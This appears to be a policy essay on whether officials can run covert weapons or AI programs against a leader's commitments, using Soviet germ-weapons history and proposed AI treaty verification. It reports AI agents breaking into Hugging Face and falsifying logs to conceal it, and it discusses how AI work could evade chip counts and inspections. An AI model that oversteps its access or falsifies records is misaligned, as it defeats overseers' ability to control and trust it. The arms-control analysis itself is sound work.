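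Criminal law can make officials face more of the consequences of a violation. Soviet officials said in 1990 that they were considering such a law, but the Russian government later prosecuted Mirzayanov, who had reported the work. A law against secret violations would need to protect people who report them and assign cases to a prosecutor who does not answer to the ministry under investigation.

Frequent dismissals can deter violations by shortening the time managers expect to benefit from them. In the example, the organization has a 98% chance each year of remaining in place. If the leader replaced its managers often enough to cut their chance to 80%, and the penalty for exposure stayed at 30, their expected result would fall from +38 to about +2. The leader would not have to detect any violations. However, managers who expect to leave soon may be tempted by violations with immediate benefits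 and delayed penalties. New managers from the same small circle would also probably share the old ones' loyalties.

Leaders have often rewarded officials they should have been monitoring. In 1991 Gorbachev personally gave the Lenin Prize, a high Soviet honour, to the generals in charge of chemical weapons, including Kuntsevich. A former employee of the Moscow laboratory said the generals had based their application on an older nerve agent because that was safer than mentioning Novichok, so Gorbachev may not have known what else they were making. The next year Yeltsin gave Kuntsevich his disarmament post.

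A second agency with the right to inspect the first would give a leader another source of information. If it had a 10% chance each year of finding a hidden program, it would deter the organization as much as the 180 insiders would. It would need its own scientists with security clearances, the right to enter without notice and a head who reported directly to the leader. Soviet leaders had a powerful security service inside every Biopreparat institute, but its job was to keep the program secret. After 1991 its successor was supposed to police the armed forces, but Waller complains that it pursued the scientists instead.

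All these controls depend on a leader who wants to know about violations. A leader who fears what an inspector might find can avoid appointing one, so foreign governments may have to make the appointment a condition of their help.

### Whether to excuse a leader who did not know

Foreign governments that accept a leader's ignorance as an excuse will probably hear it more often. In the earlier example of a leader who prefers not to ask, staying ignorant still carried an expected loss of 6. If foreign governments forgive ignorance completely, that loss falls to zero, and he has even less reason to appoint an auditor or read a warning.

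Baker's trust in Shevardnadze shows how easily a foreign official can accept the excuse of ignorance. Baker told Frontline he believed the Soviet military and intelligence agencies had not told Shevardnadze about the program, because in his experience Shevardnadze's word had always been good. Yet Lev Zaikov had addressed his letter on the program to both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze. Baker did not have that letter and was relying on his own judgement of Shevardnadze's character, and a practised liar could have exploited that trust.

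Punishing a cooperative leader may strengthen the people responsible for the violation. Hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and harsh sanctions that summer could have helped them by making his policy towards the West look like a failure. A penalty that brings down the leader may also leave the organization in place under his successor. Punishment can also discourage honesty. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 what Gorbachev had denied, and if he had lost Western aid as a result, the next leader with a similar secret would have had good reason to keep it.

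Governments could avoid both dangers by excusing a leader for violations he did not know about and judging him by what he does once he is told. They could ask him to open the suspect sites, protect the witnesses and remove the officials who lied to him, all by agreed dates. Yeltsin would have met part of this standard in April 1992, when he banned biological weapons work, but failed it later when he kept the generals who had advised him to continue it. Pervez Musharraf removed A.Q. Khan from his laboratory but refused to let foreign investigators question him.

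Such a test is hardest on a leader who wants to comply but lacks the power to make his organization do so. Missing the dates would not prove that he had lied, and penalties would not give him that power. Foreign governments would have to act on the organization directly, by publishing what they know about it, paying its scientists to leave and sheltering people who inform on it.

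## Whether security agencies could run covert AI work against a leader's commitment

Boris Yeltsin banned germ-weapons work in 1992 but could not get his own military institutes to admit inspectors. A president who promised to limit AI development would likewise depend on agencies that work in secret, and they would have to restrict computers and software they also need for permitted work.

### What there is to violate in December 2026

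No binding international agreement limits how capable an AI system a state may build. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how to involve other countries. None of these would limit what either country develops. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of that round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the round's results were not yet clear in early December.

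An AI arms control treaty does not look close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls one "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI).

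Trump and Xi have made one commitment that an armed service could break. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

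The rest of the question therefore concerns a future agreement. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs, the computation that turns data into a working model, that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. The draft also bans some research, because better methods would let developers build stronger systems within the computing limits.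 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Secret AI work that is already legal

Security agencies already do AI work in secret, so they could break such a commitment by carrying on. In July 2025 the US Defense Department's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Earlier that year OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Chinese official documents mostly describe aims. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan call for the "intelligentization" of the armed forces, meaning the use of AI in weapons and command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military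 has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

These programs violate no agreement, and the leaders of both countries want them. But if the leaders later signed a ban, the agencies would still have the models, the chips and the cleared staff. Graham Allison's account of organizations predicts that the work would continue until somebody rewrote the orders and the budget. Some directors might also think an earlier secret directive still authorized the work, as William Harvey of the CIA did when he took over the plot to kill Castro without telling the agency's new director.

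AI laws often exempt security agencies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The American government's April 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public. There are good reasons for these exemptions, since an intelligence agency can't publish descriptions of its tools. But they also mean no ordinary regulator has the staff, clearances or legal right to enter an agency's AI laboratory. A government that implemented a treaty by amending its existing AI law would probably leave the same gap.

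The planned incident channel could have this gap too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A duty that applied only to companies would not cover an accident inside an intelligence agency. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Beijing or Washington could assure the other, after such an incident, that it was not mounting a deliberate attack. If an agency's system had caused the incident, the president would have to rely on that agency for his answer, as Gorbachev relied on his defence officials.

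### The afterlife of Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Total Information Awareness to search large collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for signs that terrorists were planning an attack. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran it. Many Americans objected that it would put everyone under surveillance. Congress barred further money for the program in a defence spending act that President George W. Bush signed in September 2003.

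The same section of the act exempted tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex described. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of the program's main parts had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The prototype that linked the search tools was now called "Basketball", and a set of software to help officials anticipate attacks was now called "Topsail".

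The agencies did not defy anyone. Congress wrote the exception, members with access could read the annex, and Bush had never promised to end the research, so "Approved" fits best of the five grades. The case is only a distant parallel to a treaty, since no foreign government had been promised anything. It is more useful as an example of how easily software research can move. The new sponsor did not need to build a factory, and a new name and a secret budget line were enough to make most of the public think the work had ended. Even with a free press and a legislature that had objected to the program, more than two years passed before a journalist reported where its parts had gone.

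### Research that needs few chips and few people

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on research into more capable AI. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. The researchers who developed about half of these methods used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. Such a cluster would also be well under the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips, so its owner could keep it outside the monitored facilities.

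A small cluster is useful for trying out ideas but poor for confirming that they work in large training runs. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, eight chips would complete 10²¹ operations in about three days. Sixteen chips would take two weeks to reach 10²², the level at which the draft requires approval, and four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and that the benefits of several of the most important methods change when the training run is large. An agency restricted to small experiments might collect dozens of promising methods without knowing which would work at scale. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power slows research.

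AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could also reduce the number of people who have to keep the secret. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. In the earlier Biopreparat example, 180 insiders made exposure likely enough that the organization would lose slightly by continuing. With ten, it would gain about 34.

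The same change would help inspectors in one respect. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. Inspectors could require a developer to keep a record of every instruction its agents receive, whereas they could hardly require a person to record every conversation. But they would have to know about the agents first, and Scher notes that small models can run on ordinary consumer computers.

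AI agents could also violate an agreement without any official deciding to. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If a security agency gave agents a broad research goal, they could likewise run forbidden experiments, and the agency's director might tell the president in good faith that nobody had broken the rules.

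### What a large training run needs

The chips for a large run are much harder to hide, though the cost depends greatly on the run's size. The table uses the same assumed chip speed and a 90-day training run. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
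|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 260 | $8 million | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | $80 million | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | $800 million | 36 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 260,000 | $8 billion | 360 megawatts |

The ban would start at the first row, and a defence ministry could easily hide that sum. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would need roughly 1,000 chips costing $32 million in total. That is about a quarter of what Biopreparat spent in a year, by Urban's figure and Alibek's exchange rate. With staff, failed runs and preliminary experiments, the whole project would cost several times more. Even so, the argument that a leader would notice the spending is convincing only for the last two rows.

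Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce dangerous abilities. They also warn that as methods improve, a run of the same size produces a more capable model. An agency could therefore have a smaller run to hide each year, especially if it was also doing forbidden research.

The managers of a large covert AI training project would have a harder time getting what they needed from their own state than did the managers of the Soviet germ-weapons program, which had dozens of sites.

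| Requirement | Soviet germ-weapons program | Large covert AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Special equipment | Fermenters and mills, which medicine and farming also use | Advanced chips, which a handful of companies make |
| Sites | Factories disguised as makers of medicines | A data centre, perhaps inside a larger permitted one |
| Power | About what a civilian factory would use | Up to the output of a power station |
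| Skilled staff | Biologists, all of whom worked for the state | Engineers, many of whom work for private companies |
| Money | Hidden in the budgets of several ministries | From millions to billions of dollars |
| Proof that it works | Tests on animals on a remote island | Tests on the same computers |

Staff may be the biggest difference. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI research. An American agency that wanted a few hundred of the best would have to hire them from companies, where colleagues would notice them leaving, or contract with the companies themselves. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the two governments were probably working on a bomb. The Soviet state,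 by contrast, employed every biologist and could decide what each one published.

China's government has more control over Chinese companies than the American government has over American ones. China also has its own chipmaker, SMIC, so foreigners would find it harder to count China's chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they could still get because China was building its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, a covert Chinese project would for some years have to use weaker chips, and therefore more of them, or take chips from companies that had already bought them.

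The last row of the table shows an advantage for an agency hiding AI work. The agency can test an AI model without anything leaving the building, whereas Soviet scientists had to spray germs over animals on Vozrozhdeniye Island, and American photographs of the island could raise suspicions.

An agency could also do covert AI work without building a new data centre. Under an agreement, it would presumably still run data centres for permitted work, such as translating intercepted messages. Its managers could divert a tenth of the chips in a permitted centre of 26,000 and complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Satellite photographs and electricity bills would look the same. Inspectors could detect this only by seeing what the chips were doing, and the agency would resist that because the same chips held its secrets.

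### Which checks would reach a military site

Scher lists 28 possible checks. Eight deal with covert projects, and he informally ranks these by costs and benefits, putting whistleblowers first. Most of the other 20 apply to organizations that have declared themselves, to declared chips, or to the spread of AI systems and methods. An undeclared military laboratory would not face the full-time auditors and automatic code review that he proposes for companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

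| Check | Could it reach a secret military site? |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Yes, if an insider is willing to take the risk |
| Interviews with staff | Only staff whom inspectors already know about |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes, though it would probably miss small projects |
| Chip accounting | It could show that chips are missing, but not where they went |
| Challenge inspections | Yes, if the treaty covers military sites |
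| A leader's public declaration | Yes, if the leader means it |
| Auditors and code review | Only if the state declares the site |

Scher proposes giving whistleblowers secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He models the rewards on the American financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because states rarely pay fines for breaking treaties. Asylum matters more for someone who works at a military site. Vil Mirzayanov went to prison in Moscow for describing a chemical weapons program, while Vladimir Pasechnik could speak freely in Britain.

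Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may question staff at the sites they visit, which sets a precedent for interviews under an AI agreement. Scher suggests that a scientist's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. But a scientist is unlikely to admit a violation in front of the official who ordered it. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people outside the country and to take their families out too. An AI agreement could copy that rule, but a government hiding a project can leave the project's staff off the list that inspectors receive.

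Inspectors would start counting chips at the few companies that make them. Scher and colleagues propose combining the tracking of new chips with mandatory reporting, monitoring of power use and searches for chips that owners had already bought. Chips bound for a military site would be counted before they arrived. If a factory sold 100,000 chips and inspectors could find only 97,000, the missing 3,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three months. However, chips also break, and smugglers resell them. If honest owners typically lost 2% of their chips, about 2,000 of the missing 3,000 would have an innocent explanation. The remaining 1,000 could be in a secret project, or could be missing from the count because of unusually poor record-keeping.

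Intelligence agencies don't need another government's permission to watch a site, and since the 1970s treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs because its only notable physical traces are chips and data centres. Spies could still look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and leaked messages.

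Another drawback of relying on intelligence agencies is that the agency looking for foreign violations might be running one at home. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would support separate verification by the United States and China, so each president would learn of the other country's cheating largely from his own spies. An agency that wanted to continue forbidden work would have a reason to exaggerate its findings, as the KGB and the Soviet General Staff did about American weapons. A leader could reduce this risk by having outside officials check the agency's claims about foreign projects.

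Inspections at short notice could in principle reach any site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse, though no member has used this right. Scher would have an international judge, whom the host country had accepted, approve searches of buildings, files and computers. Delays before entry would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. The convention gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside the perimeter. Workers could hardly dismantle and scrub a nerve agent plant in that time, but they could wipe a cluster's storage in an afternoon. Inspectors would then find the chips but need another source, such as an insider, to learn what the chips had been used for.

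The proposal most relevant to disobedience is for major world leaders to declare publicly that taking part in restricted research is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then the director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages. But CIA staff did not find the jar of shellfish toxin until 1975, so those who remembered the jar either did not think the order covered it or did not want to report it.

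A declaration of this kind could name every agency it covers, in writing, and cancel all earlier permissions, which would remove some of the excuses officials have used. Nathan Gordon of the CIA, who kept the toxin, said he thought Nixon's order applied only to the Defense Department. An officer who received a vague hint from above would also have a reason to refuse it or ask for written orders. That would make it harder for a leader to approve a violation quietly while denying it, so a leader who wanted that freedom might avoid making the declaration.

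Scher does not count the declaration as verification in the usual sense, because foreign governments could see it without learning whether anyone obeyed, as with Yeltsin's public decree. They would have more reason to trust a leader who also let staff report violations to someone outside their own agency, protected them from prosecution for revealing secrets, and dismissed the first director who broke the rule.

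### Judging the three kinds of covert work

An agency is unlikely to carry out a very large training run against its leader's wishes. At 10²⁶ operations or more, it would need hundreds of millions of dollars, chips that foreign governments are trying to count, and engineers who could leave and reveal the work. Runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations are more plausible, particularly in a data centre the agency already has. The leader could find these runs by sending experts from another agency to check what the chips were doing. If he never sent them, the violation could last for years, and "tolerated" would be a fairer grade than "deceived".

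A leader may also be more tempted by AI than by germ weapons. In the earlier example of time horizons, the leader stopped the program because the payoff was ten years away and he would probably have left office by then. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems able to do AI research might produce far more capable ones within months or a few years. If the payoff came after three years, the same leader would expect to gain 44 and lose 9, so he would continue. The organization would still want to continue, but it would no longer have to hide the work from him. A large covert project is therefore more likely to be one that the leader ordered or approved. He might still refuse if he believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that success could kill everyone, including him.

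Small-scale research is the covert AI work most likely to escape a leader's control. It needs a few chips, a few people and no new building, and the staff could describe it as defensive or as a study of what rivals might do. Its closest counterparts are the CIA's toxin and the software that moved to the NSA. One such project would probably do limited harm, since its methods would remain unproven at scale. But methods are easy to store, and a state that had collected them for years could build a stronger system quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union's idle germ factories gave it a similar advantage. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. An agency whose staff believed their orders protected them from prosecution might not reduce its effort at all.

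The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would often allow the use of existing models, because they want to keep today's AI applications available. An agency could run a permitted model in secret without breaking the agreement. It would break the agreement if it used the model for forbidden research, and the only difference would be the instructions it gave the model. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can read those instructions, but nobody outside the agency can if the model runs on the agency's own classified computers.

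The understanding that Bessent described in November is also a commitment about how AI is used, and an armed service could break it without a hidden facility. Liao told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. If an officer had to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, he would have less than two and a half minutes for each, but the service could still report truthfully that a human had approved every one. To check whether humans were really in control, a president who had promised it would need to know how long the officer spent on each decision and how many he rejected. Neither president has yet said that anyone will collect those figures.
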